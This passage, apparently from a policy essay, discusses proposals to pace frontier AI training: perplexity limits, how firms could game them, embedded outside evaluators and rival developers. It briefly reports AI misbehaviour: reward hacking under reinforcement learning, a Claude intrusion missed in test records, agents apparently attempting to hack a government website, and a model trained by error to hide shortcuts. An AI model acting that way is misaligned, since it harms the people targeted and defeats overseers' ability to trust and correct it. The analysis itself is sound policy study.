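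If a model gives a probability of 1/2 to one word and 1/8 to the next, the product is 1/16 and the perplexity is 4. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. Lower perplexity means better prediction. Developers can calculate perplexity with little compute during pretraining, before they know what the finished model can do, and two companies can compare their models on the same text.

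Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable, is easy to game, and would push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning.

The last objection matters most for misalignment. Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at hacking or research without making it better at predicting text. A company that had reached its perplexity limit could therefore keep improving its model through reinforcement learning, the form of training in which models learn unintended ways to earn a reward. Companies could also game the limit. They normally want high scores on tests of ability, but under a limit they would want their models to look weaker than they were, and they could train a model to predict ordinary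 text badly while keeping its other skills.

Perplexity could still be useful as a warning. The evaluator METR used OpenAI's data to calculate, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (November 2026), that a closely related measure had improved about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. At that rate, a model would take one month to reach a threshold that would once have taken seven. A limit would probably have to combine perplexity with tests of what finished models can do and a record of the computing power that went into them.

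In a short commentary, *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) called OpenAI's proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is fair if a developer can raise the limit whenever it is satisfied with its own safeguards. But if someone else has to approve the evidence first, even a rising limit could stop a company for months.

### Who gains from going slower

Some sceptics see the pauses as publicity. Liu quotes people online who thought laboratories might learn to blame safety whenever a training run went badly, since outsiders could not tell whether that was the real reason. Customers could not check from OpenAI's explanation whether it had finished strengthening its safeguards. This suspicion is somewhat plausible for the August pause, but less so for the September one, which followed disclosures that embarrassed the company.

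Others think the leading companies want to protect their position. The commentary on Huxiu argues that outside audits, compulsory standards and international coordination would legally entrench the industry's current ranking, because a company that slows down while it is behind will never catch up. Anthropic, which has a strong model and more revenue than OpenAI, would benefit if everyone slowed down together. A rich company can also afford risk assessments and audits more easily than a new one can.

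However, parts of Amodei's proposal are hard to explain as self-protection. Mowshowitz (2026), *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei as saying that a federal law should mostly be a minimum that states may exceed, and that companies should remain liable for harm caused by carelessness even if they comply with the law. A company trying to protect itself would probably want the opposite. Mowshowitz supports both points, but thinks that Anthropic's safety standards are far too low and that its efforts to stay ahead encourage others to race.

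Self-interest matters mainly because it can change. A company that is ahead has reason to support a slowdown that preserves its lead. If a competitor overtook Anthropic, slowing down would keep Anthropic in second place. The delays it promised under its Responsible Scaling Policy already depend partly on whether it is ahead.

A company that slows down alone may also lose customers. According to Lotz, both Anthropic and OpenAI have acknowledged the competitive disadvantage. The loss may be small at first, because a delay in training does not make existing products worse. It grows when a rival releases a better model and business customers rebuild their software around it. Those customers may not return after the pause ends.

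### Evaluators inside both companies

Alder would find it easier to slow down if it could see that Birch had done the same, but neither wants to show its research to the other. An evaluator who works inside both companies could tell each whether the other is keeping its promise, without revealing how either company's models work. Amodei compares this with banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's own staff.

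Anthropic put this into practice first. *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that six people from METR had access similar to that of Anthropic's employees. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The four groups work within agreed scopes and publish independently, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays. OpenAI followed Anthropic within about a month, which fits Amodei's idea of a "Race to the Top", although the White House accord had also encouraged such arrangements.

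METR now works at both companies, so it could in principle check a mutual promise. A large pretraining run occupies many thousands of chips for weeks or months and would be hard to hide from someone who could see how the company used its data centres. Anthropic's 14-day rule would be harder to check, because evaluators would need records of every use of the new model and would have to distinguish capability research from safety research, even though the two often involve the same experiments.

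Six people cannot read everything, so the evaluators will depend heavily on automated searches and on what staff tell them. Anthropic's own first search of its test records missed one of Claude's intrusions. Evaluators can still notice things that a company has missed or not announced. Transluce reported, before OpenAI gave it access, that agents apparently belonging to OpenAI had tried and failed to hack into a Department of Education website. Condon wrote that OpenAI had not confirmed this.

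A check on a rival must also arrive in time. If OpenAI delays a report by two months, Anthropic may not learn that a slowdown has ended until OpenAI has a new model. In Fudenberg and Koh's main model, such a delay can make pacing collapse at moderate levels of danger. The evaluators would need permission to give a short answer quickly, such as whether a prohibited run had started, and send the details later. They would also need legal advice, because an organisation that carries terms between two competitors could become part of an alleged agreement.

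Both companies invited their evaluators voluntarily and could presumably end the arrangement. If one did, its rival would treat the evaluators' sudden departure as a warning. Amodei wants the law to require embedded evaluators, which would stop companies from removing them and extend the checks to companies that have not invited any.

### Developers who did not join

Anthropic's delay and OpenAI's proposals do not bind their trailing competitors. On 12 October, a month after Amodei's essay, Meta introduced Muse Wonder, then its most capable model, along with a fuller version, and it added a much cheaper model within weeks. Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, scored Muse Wonder at 44 on its index of model capability, compared with 65 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Meta is therefore well behind the leaders, and it narrows the gap whenever they wait.

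According to the subscribers' lawsuit, the leaders of Google and SpaceXAI were among those who publicly favoured a slowdown, but neither company appears to have announced a delay like Anthropic's. In October, Google published a safety report on its Gemini 4 Argon model, which described a training error that had taught a model to hide some of its shortcuts. Other companies can learn from such a report whether or not they slow down, but they can't tell from it how fast Google is moving.

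The evidence from China covers officials and commentators better than developers. China's economic planning agency said on 3 November that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life of an AI system. That month, the Communist Party journal Qiushi published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, which warned that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Such concern among China's leaders might lead to limits on Chinese companies, but standards can make models safer without slowing their development.

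The commentary on Huxiu advises China to keep its own pace, treat safety as an ability to develop rather than as something that slows it down, and take advantage of American opposition to new data centres. It warns that a slowdown could leave China behind forever, while Trump fears that one would cost the United States its lead. The two fears concern different slowdowns, since China would gain ground if only American companies slowed down but would stay behind if both sides slowed equally. Plan A tries to address both fears by enforcing a tie, but this would require the United States to give up its lead.
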